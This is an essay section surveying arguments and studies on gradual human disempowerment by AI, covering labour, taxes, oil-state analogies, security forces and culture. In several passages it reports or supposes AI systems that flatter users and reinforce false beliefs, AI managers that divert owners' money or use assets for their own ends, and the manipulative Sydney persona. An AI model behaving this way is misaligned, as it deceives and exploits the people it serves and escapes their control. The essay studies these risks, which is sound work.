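Evidence collected by November 2025 showed little disruption. Using administrative records from Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms' adoption of AI chatbots had no effect on employment, and that workers who used the chatbots saved about 3% of their time. In American surveys from August and November 2024, users reported saving 5.4% of their time, or 1.4% averaged over all workers. Studies of particular occupations found much larger gains, from 15% to 56%. In another report, 40% of firms had implemented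 general-purpose language models but only 5% had successfully implemented custom AI tools. Data from Anthropic and Microsoft showed that people in physical occupations, such as transport and food preparation, used language models less than others.

Kording and Marinescu read the small gains as a sign of saturation, but a simpler explanation is that the tools were weak and new. In October 2025, the best AI agent still failed nearly every freelance project in the Remote Labor Index, and agents that weak will not displace many freelancers. The Danish and American figures therefore show that chatbots had not displaced many workers when the data were collected, but they don't show whether this was because more intelligence adds little to the economy or because the economy had not yet received much of it.

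National averages would also be slow to show the losses that Kulveit and colleagues expect. A firm that foresees automation can stop hiring trainees without dismissing anyone, and its total employment may hardly change for years. The first to lose out would be young people who never get a first job in the field, and studies that follow only existing staff would miss them.

Kording and Marinescu note that routine jobs fell from 49% of cognitive jobs in 1976–1989 to about 35% in 2018. If computers caused the whole decline, they had automated perhaps 14% of intelligence work by then. Yet Kulveit and colleagues describe the labour share over this period as remarkably stable. This favours the sceptics, although no one can tell from it how workers would fare as the last 14% was automated.

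### If people own the machines

In Korinek and Suh's main model, a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital, so when wages collapse, it loses labour income but gains capital income. Tom Davidson centres his objection on this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He grants that people may stop earning wages, but he does not see why they would stop receiving income.

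Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, developers can quickly make more computing power to run them, until competition between AI systems drives their pay down to what it costs to keep them running. If they still earn more than that, people could tax the income at over 50%. Capable AI systems could meanwhile invest people's money for them. He also doesn't think competition forces anyone to give AI systems property of their own, since people can compete just as well by letting AI make money on their behalf without oversight.

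In the two-input example with an elasticity of 2, this means the 69% of income that workers no longer receive goes to other people rather than to machines. Davidson accepts that these people may be few and expects economic power to become highly concentrated, but he thinks even this is far from the disempowerment of everyone. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved technical alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

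Extreme inequality could cost most people their economic influence even if AI systems own nothing. Philip Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that some of the most valuable AI companies are private, so sovereign investors can buy into them while ordinary American retirement accounts cannot. Under full automation, poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. Large fortunes might last indefinitely if heirs could keep them intact in a stable world. Trammell thinks that unless the rich became unprecedentedly generous, only a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme.

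Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) challenges the idea that owning capital would keep humanity in charge. Millidge allows that people could live as rentiers on the output of an AI economy, and says this may be the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human perspective. But he does not expect it to happen by default in a competitive AI economy, even if people own everything at the start. He compares people in this position to the eighteenth-century aristocracy. A duke could own half a county when the first cotton mills opened and have no part in the new industry, and his descendants could be rich for generations while factory owners gained influence at their expense.

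How quickly something similar could happen depends on how much of the return the owners receive. Suppose that people own 99% of all assets, AI systems control 1%, and everything earns 10% a year. If people spend two percentage points of their return and the AI systems reinvest all of theirs, the AI systems will need about 250 years to control half of all assets. If assets earn 20% but people's holdings grow by only 10%, because the software that manages them keeps the difference, it takes only about eight years. AI systems would therefore disempower people only slowly if they merely saved more. The faster scenario requires AI managers that divert money from the owners, which is misalignment in the ordinary sense. This supports Davidson's claim that the argument depends on misalignment more than its proponents admit.

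A weak world model would also slow this route, because owners lose money when software invests badly. Clients can compare their returns with a stock index, and they will leave a manager that predicts markets poorly. They are less protected against a manager that invests well but keeps too much of the gain, particularly if every rival does the same.

Davidson also tries to build the most plausible case against his own view, in which AI systems are misaligned but do not seek power. Many firms compete to sell these systems, and customers come to like the ones that flatter them and play down the risks. People persuade themselves that it is acceptable for an AI to spend resources on its own projects. Some careful investors keep their wealth, but they use AI less and start fewer companies, so they become a shrinking minority. Davidson finds this version more convincing than he expected. Property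 rights cannot prevent this outcome, because it comes from a change in what owners want.

One can also doubt that a smaller human share would be bad. A reader commenting on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong argues that if AI agents deserve control over the future as human children do, a peaceful and gradual loss of human influence is much less troubling. The reader also doubts that the aristocracy was ever a single class with a common interest in holding back industry. If the reader is right, that is a problem for Davidson's argument, which relies on a few powerful people being able to coordinate.

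### Could AI systems own assets?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. The closest thing to a detailed legal plan is in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. AI systems would run it, but identifiable people would have to own it. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other AI systems, and the law would recognise only actions that carried the certificate.

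When an AI agent causes harm today, investigators may not be able to work out which agent did it or who was responsible. An A-corp is meant to provide accountability by leading them to a human owner and holding assets that a court could seize. Company law would have to change to allow this. Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be natural persons. Wyoming and Tennessee have moved some way towards allowing it by recognising organisations that make decisions through software.

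Under this plan, people own the assets and AI systems manage them. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to guard their company's resources carefully, because they need computing power to pursue any goal. They also expect badly run A-corps to go out of business, leaving those that pursue a consistent set of goals. Those goals would generally be the managers', which need not match the owner's. An owner who noticed a mismatch could take the assets as dividends and close the company. But if the company were performing well, the owner might rationally prefer to let the AI managers use some of its assets for their own ends, as a kind of salary.

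If an AI works better when it receives a share, its owner and the owner's rivals have a reason to let it have capital, which weakens Davidson's claim that competition gives nobody such a reason. But giving an AI a share makes sense only if the AI has goals of its own, so it depends on some degree of misalignment.

Arbel and colleagues reply to the worry about gradual disempowerment that, without A-corps, the gains from automation may well go to the few companies that develop the technology. They add that people could still vote, tax A-corps, and ban them from critical sectors. People's power would then depend on the state rather than the economy, because an owner who does none of a company's work and cannot follow its decisions can close it only if a court will enforce the order.

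## States that need their citizens less

Courts protect owners' rights only as long as the state has some reason to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states treat their citizens well largely because they need them to pay taxes, fight, staff offices and obey most laws voluntarily. They follow the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made states more responsive to their citizens. Countries competing with their neighbours needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, so governments built schools and extended political rights.

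AI could make the state less dependent on its citizens to pay taxes, staff the security forces, and do legal and administrative work. Only replacing people in the security forces seems to require machines that can act physically, and even there a government might manage with fewer people and better information.

### Taxes

If AI takes over paid work, it removes the income that governments tax most. In the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in roughly half of all tax revenue. (People also pay income tax on dividends and rents, but workers pay much of a country's sales tax out of their wages.)

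Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly people cut back on taxed work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60%, the ceiling is 46% of national income. The ceiling falls to 27% at a labour share of 31%, the figure in the earlier example where AI easily substitutes for physical work. At a labour share of 10%, the ceiling is 9.5%, and the government would have to take 95% of wages to reach it.

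A state's dependence on workers for tax revenue falls only as fast as labour's share of income, and that share could stay high as long as physical labour is scarce.

If labour's share of income collapses, the government will have to tax AI companies or their products and give some of the money to people who can no longer earn. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. People who used to finance the government would live on what it gave them, so it would gain leverage over them.

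Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The surcharge would be a percentage of the customer's bill, for example 10%. It would apply only to final consumers, and each country would collect it on the AI used there, so countries without AI companies could also raise revenue. This tax would make the treasury depend on what people buy, unlike a tax on automated companies' profits. But that would give people little leverage if they bought AI services with government benefits.

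Davidson suggests in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the state could give everyone a sum of money once, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. A commenter who replied on Kulveit's behalf objected that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, whereas pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. The gift would free people from annual decisions about benefits, but they would depend more than ever on the state to protect their property.

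### What oil money does to governments

Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it gets more of its revenue from foreign payments, typically for oil, than from taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues treat such states as an early example of what could happen when governments get their revenue from AI. Rulers who collect little tax face fewer demands from the public, and they can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

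In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether oil makes countries less democratic. He measured democracy on a scale from 0 to 10, and reliance on oil by the value of fuel exports relative to GDP. He then estimated the effect of oil reliance on the democracy score five years later, allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. The more a country relied on oil, the less democratic it tended to become. Fuel exports of about 45% of GDP, the level of Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait in the mid-1990s, lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. The effect shrank by about 40% when he allowed for the particular histories of the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

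Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, while farm exports did not. Mines and oil wells employ few people and pay much of their proceeds to the state, whereas farms employ many people and their proceeds go mostly to private owners. A heavily automated economy that the state could tax would be more like mining than farming in these respects.

Ross also tested how oil might harm democracy. If it does so because rulers tax people less, accounting for taxes should reduce oil's apparent effect. Doing so reduced it by 17%, while accounting for government spending reduced it by 7% and military spending by 6%. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when Ross looked two or three years after a change in taxes. Low taxes are therefore a weaker explanation than the comparison with AI suggests.

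Lasting differences between countries other than oil may also be the real reason some are less democratic. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country only with itself over time, and Ross reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he did so. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, applied this approach to data going back to 1800 and found no systematic sign that resources hold back democracy. They also traced 53 countries that relied on resources and concluded that resources had helped or not affected the politics of 45.

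Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that both sides were partly right. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the late 1960s a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments got the money only when they nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, mostly in the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often. The result held when they compared each country with itself over time. They also pointed out that tracing only resource-rich countries proves little, because countries without oil moved much further towards democracy in the same period.

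If oil harms democracy only when the government gets the money, the comparison with AI is limited. Many countries will use AI that foreign companies own, and Irwin and colleagues note that multinational companies can shift their profits to low-tax countries. A government in this position would be like that of an oil-producing country in the 1950s. It would lose its workers' taxes without gaining the AI companies' profits, so it would be poor rather than independent of its citizens.

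The evidence also comes mainly from dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. Ross's model predicts that a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada remained democracies while resource revenue helped them to industrialise, and suggest that the curse may exist only in certain periods or places. The record is stronger evidence that AI revenue would help dictators stay in power than that it would undo an established democracy. However, even the richest oil state has needed people to run its ministries and police, so the comparison with oil may understate what AI could do.

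### The security forces

Soldiers and police officers restrain a government through their family ties and their ability to refuse orders. AI could weaken both restraints, but different parts of military and police work require very different abilities.

Surveillance is mostly cognitive work. Once someone has installed the cameras, software can match faces to photographs, read messages and work out who meets whom. Arresting people and guarding prisons require people or robots on the spot. Armies also need to hold territory and repair their equipment. A government would therefore need physically competent machines to replace its whole army, and the objection that disempowerment requires physical competence is strongest in this case.

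But a government may not need to replace its forces if it can shrink them. Suppose a country with 30 million adults employs 200,000 police officers at $10,000 a year to contain protests wherever they break out. If software could identify the 2,000 people who organise the protests, the government could arrest them before anyone reached the streets, and would need only 10,000 officers. It could recruit them all from one loyal region, pay each $50,000, and still cut its wage bill from $2 billion to $500 million. Far fewer families would have a relative in the police, and the officers would have much more to lose by refusing an order.

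This works only if the software is extremely accurate. If it flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else, its list will contain 1,800 organisers and about 300,000 people who have organised nothing. Ten thousand officers could not deal with them all. To reduce the mistaken names to 3,000, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than one person in 10,000. So a government with a weak model of how people behave would still need a large police force. A ruthless government might accept a cruder list and rely on fear, at the risk of provoking the unrest it wanted to prevent.

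Ross found a faint historical parallel. Countries that exported more oil spent more on their armed forces relative to the size of their economies, but they did not have significantly more military personnel. The extra money seems to have gone to equipment or higher pay rather than recruits. He could not tell how much of the spending was for use against their own people, and the link between military spending and weaker democracy was only marginally statistically significant.

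### Law and administration

Drafting a law, deciding a benefit claim and writing a judgment are cognitive work, so AI could take over much of it without any physical competence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would want this because software can process more information than officials can and apply a policy more consistently. They add that software a government can control will not take bribes, build up its own power base or object on grounds of conscience.

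Citizens would benefit from less corruption and faster decisions, but they would lose officials' discretion. For example, a clerk who sees that a widow missed a deadline because of her husband's funeral may accept her form anyway. The office can also learn from such exceptions that the rule is too strict. Software that applied the rule perfectly would not give the office this information unless someone designed it to.

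Governments have started to use AI for all three kinds of work. In April 2025, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a new office that would use AI to help draft and revise laws. That October, two American federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI tools to prepare court orders that contained false quotations and other serious errors. In January 2026, Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began a six-year trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. A clinician has to confirm every refusal, but the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves.

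People formally make the final decision in all these cases, but the two court orders show that this can be a weak safeguard. The judges issued the orders without noticing the errors, which lawyers in the cases caught. Each side in a court case has a reason to read every line. A patient who is refused a treatment rarely has a lawyer, and older automated benefits systems made errors for years before anyone stopped them.

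Kulveit and colleagues worry that laws may become too complex for people to follow. If AI drafts a law and other AI systems interpret it, nobody has a strong reason to keep it short or readable, and officials who want to check the system may have to ask another AI what it did. An AI without an accurate world model could still write such laws, because producing 400 pages of plausible clauses is much easier than predicting how a tax rule will change people's behaviour. If the rule works badly, most of the harm will fall on the people who have to obey it.

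### Would governments gain by restricting people?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the general form of this argument the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse. They worry that a government or company whose income comes from AI rather than from people's work has less reason to invest in people.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, went further in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He argued that governments will gain by actively restricting their citizens. In his view, liberal democracy spread because it gave countries stronger economies and armies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed", he said.

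Duvenaud also thinks work makes it easier for a government to allow freedom. People with jobs can't block roads all day, and a government whose economy depends on them has to let them move around without asking permission. If 30% or 40% of people had no work, they could protest full time, with AI to help them organise, and Duvenaud doubts that a state could survive this if it allowed as much protest as it does today. Governments that restricted civil liberties would then have an advantage over those that did not. When Wiblin pointed out the apparent tension that people would lose their political power because they had become so good at using it, Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant.

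Duvenaud adds that when everyone earns a living, one person's success takes little from the neighbours, but people who live on benefits compete for a fixed sum. A group that argues well for a larger share takes money from the others, so each group has a reason to want the others silenced. He concedes that people could instead campaign together for a larger fund.

Retired people are a counterexample. They have plenty of free time, and most live partly on money from the state, yet democracies have not taken away their rights. In many countries, politicians try harder to please them than most other voters. A defender of Duvenaud's argument could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to be old one day and would resist any attack on pensions. That protection would disappear if nobody worked. But as long as governments need people to drive, nurse and repair things, they will also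 need to let those people move about freely, so this argument depends on AI taking over physical work as well.

Voters might try to stop the process through elections. Duvenaud expects every party to promise to protect jobs and keep people in charge, but to find no workable way to do so because of competition with other countries. Yet governments do sometimes protect jobs or restrict useful technologies at some economic cost, so the outcome depends on how large that cost becomes.

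### A few powerful people, or none

Davidson agrees that states may stop caring about most citizens, but, as with the economic argument, he sees little reason to think the small group of capital owners, executives and officials left in charge would lose power too.

Davidson argues that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that a few dozen people control them. If developers have solved alignment, these people can ask a truthful, highly capable assistant what will happen if they keep competing, and it will warn them. They also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect the others to retaliate, which makes agreements easier to sustain. Davidson asks for a concrete example of a choice that would make the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of AI companies lose their power, and does not find one in the 2025 paper.

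One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that formal power doesn't guarantee real power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. The author expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the person at its head. If they served the president personally, the United States would become a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. If they served the state as a whole, the people in office would end up approving decisions they had not made.

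Davidson asked in return why leaders would not see this coming and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was driven from the throne. The history of the monarchy shows that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that they would lose that power without noticing or fighting back.

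Another co-author of the paper suggested that leaders might give up control knowingly. A ruler might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for giving an AI unrestricted control afterward. If enough rulers did this, the others would have to do the same to keep up. Leaders might also agree that cooperation would benefit them all but fail to agree on how to divide the gains. These are reasonable accounts of how a small group could fail, but they don't show that it would. Davidson's argument seems stronger, because a few dozen people have far more to lose, and far fewer people to persuade, than a whole population does.

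Most people would lose their influence whether or not a small ruling group kept control, so the distinction matters mainly for prevention. If the danger is a small ruling group, the familiar remedies are courts, elections and limits on wealth. If even the rulers would lose control, those remedies would leave people nominally in charge of institutions that no one controlled.

Davidson's case also relies on leaders wanting truthful advice. A commenter asked why, if so, political leaders so often appoint bad advisers today. Davidson granted that AI advisers might not clearly warn people about a slow loss of influence, even if they would warn them about a threat to their lives.

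## Advice, persuasion and AI-made culture

Whether leaders want truthful advice depends partly on what the people around them believe and admire. Kulveit and colleagues include this in culture, along with customs, art and media, and argue that people could lose control of culture without anyone trying to take it from them.

### Ideas that outlive their believers

The argument borrows from evolutionary biology. Recipes, religions and slogans compete for attention, and those that people pass on the most become common. Some spread because they help people, like a good way to preserve food. Others spread like parasites, by exploiting fear or vanity. But every idea has needed living people to carry it, so a belief that destroyed the people who held it could not do well for long. Communities that adopted ruinous beliefs also tended to lose out to their neighbours, though these limits were loose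 enough to allow genocides.

Suppose a sect teaches its members to refuse medicine and give up paid work. Each year, every ten members recruit three newcomers, while four of the ten die or become too ill or poor to take part. The sect therefore shrinks by a tenth a year, and if it starts with 10,000 members, it has about 50 left after fifty years. If someone sets up chatbots that recruit another 1,000 people a year from the start, however badly the members are doing, the sect stays at 10,000 members indefinitely, because it loses 4,000 a year and gains 3,000 through members and 1,000 through chatbots.

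Someone has to pay for the chatbots. If the members pay, the sect still depends on them and will run out of money when they do. The argument therefore requires a source of money or computing power that would continue if the members were ruined, such as an advertiser or a hostile government.

Printing and television also helped ideas spread, but people still created the works and decided which ones to recommend. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is the first technology that could replace people as creators, recommenders and audience. It can write a song, choose who hears it, and be the listener whose reaction shapes the next one.

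"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that people will welcome much of AI's growing role in culture. AI companions can offer more patience and affection than most people get from their friends, and AI tutors and therapists cost little. Once enough conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it will be at a disadvantage, as people who go to court without a lawyer are now.

### Selection and speed

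Today ideas spread when people find them useful, moving or funny. If AI systems produce and pass on a larger share of ideas, those that are easy for AI systems to understand and reproduce will have an advantage, whether or not they are good for people.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney was moody, defensive about its identity and sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, now adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Companies usually adjust their public chatbots to prevent this.

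The Sydney chatbot persona did little harm, and it is weak evidence that machines have taken over the selection of ideas. It spread because people found it fascinating, and it is rare in public chatbots because people decided to suppress it. But it does show that a pattern can persist in AI systems after most people have lost interest in it. This did not require anyone to plan it or any model to understand Sydney.

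AI could also speed up cultural change, which would be dangerous even if people still chose which ideas to adopt and spread. Software could refine conspiracy theories and political slogans by trial and error, as it does with advertisements. Kulveit and colleagues say that societies develop "antibodies" to harmful ideas, as they slowly learned to distrust spam email. If harmful ideas improve within weeks but the public takes years to grow wary of them, people will always be defending themselves against earlier versions.

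### Writing with AI

Abdulhai, White and colleagues tested whether AI changes what people say when they write with its help in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly allowed 55 of them to use a language model however they liked. Of the 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, including 12 who refused to let it write anything, and 27 had it write much of the essay. The 27 heavy users gave a neutral answer 68.9% more often than people without AI, and their essays resembled one another more closely. They felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as people without AI were.

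The heavy users chose to rely on AI heavily rather than being randomly assigned to do so, which limits the comparison between them and the others. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let the software write for them. The light users' essays looked much like those of people without AI, so access alone did not make essays more alike.

A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, along with an expert's comments on each. They asked three AI models to revise the essays and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly went in the same direction, even when they were asked to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for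 self-driving cars". A model asked to fix the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

Other studies suggest a smaller effect on content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the style more uniform but did not change the core content. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers rated individual stories as more creative when the writers had AI suggestions, but the stories were also more alike. It also notes that most such studies cover a single session or a limited sample, so they cannot show whether a whole culture is narrowing.

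Abdulhai and colleagues also studied how scientists review papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference. A detection program classed 21% of the 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated, although the rules prohibited this. They compared about 18,000 reviews of papers that had received one review classed as AI-generated and one classed as human-written. Scores in the AI-generated reviews were a full point higher on average, and the comments focused less on whether the research was clear and important and more on whether others could reproduce it and use it on a larger scale. No one at the conference had decided to change its standards in this way. The detector and the program that sorted the comments both make errors, but those errors alone probably don't explain a difference this large on the same papers.

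### Advice in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that the AI assistant Claude was weakening people's control over their own lives. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on the 2025 paper, and the other two worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a building project in a forest might wrongly believe that the land is scrub, adopt the AI's view that jobs matter more than wildlife, or send the council an AI-written letter that misstates their position.

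A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. One Claude model screened 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, and another rated those that passed the screening. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort someone's picture of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

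About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in some way, compared with under 1% of those about software. When Claude distorted someone's picture of reality, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with a belief they already held, such as that strangers were spying on them, and seldom by inventing one.

Signs of actual harm were less frequent. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, they had acted against their values, such as by sending a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people do not always come back to report what happened.

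Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, including those in which they had adopted a false belief, but rated conversations below average when they regretted acting on the advice. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, but the models may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in them.

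The study covers one company's assistant and analyzes each conversation separately. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. It also doesn't compare the assistant's advice with what people would have got elsewhere. Friends and astrologers can also be too quick to agree that someone's partner is a narcissist.

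### More claims per minute

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compare AI with people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three of their four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The shifts below are relative to those of a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

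| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they used a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

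In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could hardly tell when a partner made inaccurate claims.

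These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. They found no lasting effect on donations. The experiments also put human persuaders at a disadvantage, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Paid participants will also read 300-word messages that a voter might delete. However, nobody knows whether the effects would build up in people who talk to an AI every day.

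### How much the persuader has to understand

None of this requires physical competence. Persuasion does depend on how people respond, but the results don't show whether the AI predicted their responses or only learned which kinds of message tend to work.

The researchers told the AI to persuade by giving information because earlier experiments had already found that this works best, and it followed the same strategy with everyone. But volume does not fully explain its persuasiveness. At human speed, the AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, which requires relevant facts and sensible replies to what the other person has just said.

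Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game to separate the two explanations. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, each affecting three things, such as safety, speed and public trust. The target doesn't know four of the nine facts about the proposals. If it learns two particular facts, it will choose the proposal the persuader wants, but if it learns all four, it will choose a different one. The persuader therefore has to know what the target values and already knows, and reveal only the right facts. The persuader can see this information about the target in one version of the game and has to ask for it in the other.

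The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully and changed its mind only when new facts changed which proposal suited it best. OpenAI's model o3 did very well when it could see the target's values and knowledge, but no better than chance when it had to ask. Human persuaders did moderately well either way. When people played the target, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, though the difference was statistically significant only when the persuader could see the target's values and knowledge. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 associates certain cues with certain responses, without a causal model of the other person's mind.

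Models newer than o3 may have learned to ask. But the experiment shows that an AI can change a person's mind without a causal model of that person. This weakens the world-model objection when the AI is persuading voters, donors or customers, though not when it is persuading a regulator whose real concerns it would have to discover.

A weak grasp of the facts may also make a persuader only slightly less effective, because false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

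### Individual harm and collective steering

These studies measure effects on individuals, but gradual disempowerment concerns people's collective ability to steer their culture. Individual harm and collective loss of control can each occur without the other. For example, a man who comes to believe that his neighbours are spying on him is seriously harmed, but his country can still change its laws and customs as easily as before.

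The reverse case is harder to notice. Suppose ten million people vote in a close referendum, and half of them first ask an AI assistant for a balanced summary. The summary slightly favours one side and changes the votes of 2% of its readers. Those 100,000 changed votes shift the margin by two percentage points. Each reader received polite and mostly accurate information, so a study like that of Sharma and colleagues might not flag any of the conversations.

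Even that would be influence over one vote, and newspapers have long had that much influence. Losing the ability to steer would mean that people could no longer notice, debate and correct such a tilt. None of these studies tests for that loss. The conference reviews come closest, because AI changed how a scientific community judged its work without the community deciding that it should. But researchers found the change within months, and the conference can still respond.

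Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two kinds of harm could be connected. Before AI systems replace people, people working with AI will compete against people working without it. For example, if AI-assisted writers produce more but consistently say something a little different from what they mean, their work will crowd out other writers' work, and the culture will drift away from what its members value.

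### People as the buyers of culture

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson agrees that ideas have so far had to keep people economically productive, and that losing this constraint makes cultural change more frightening. But he argues that people will still be the buyers of culture as long as they have most of the money. Even if AI produces nearly everything, it will have to produce what people want, and people have strong instincts against dying. He also expects that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose content that helps them flourish will do well and be copied by others.

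One of the 2025 paper's authors replied that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture shapes what buyers ask for. As an example, he said that anonymous X accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with hardly any money influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, and that Musk's ideas have not stopped him from being exceptionally productive. Another commenter objected that ownership is little protection, since people already own companies that make money from clickbait.

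Davidson's mechanism works only if people can see the harm and connect it to its cause. The ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest that people sometimes can. Users disliked conversations that led them to send a message they regretted, because the harm was immediate and obvious. But they liked conversations that had given them false beliefs, and most of them still held those beliefs. Copying successful people may also be too slow when harm takes years to appear. Many people took up smoking because glamorous people smoked, decades before the damage was clear.

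Copying also fails when a habit benefits the person who adopts it but harms everyone else. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study that found this pattern among scientists. Researchers who used AI published more and were cited more, by a factor of three to five, but science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. A young scientist who copies her most successful colleagues will use AI too. Davidson's mechanism would then spread a habit that narrows the field, even though every scientist who adopts it visibly flourishes.

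Another commenter defends the power of buyers by pointing to the court of Louis XVI. The court read Voltaire, although he attacked the aristocracy, because witty writers were scarce and none of those who flattered the nobles was as good. The commenter argues that AI would make wit plentiful. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of the content, it could be about as entertaining as the other 99%, and people would choose the message they preferred.

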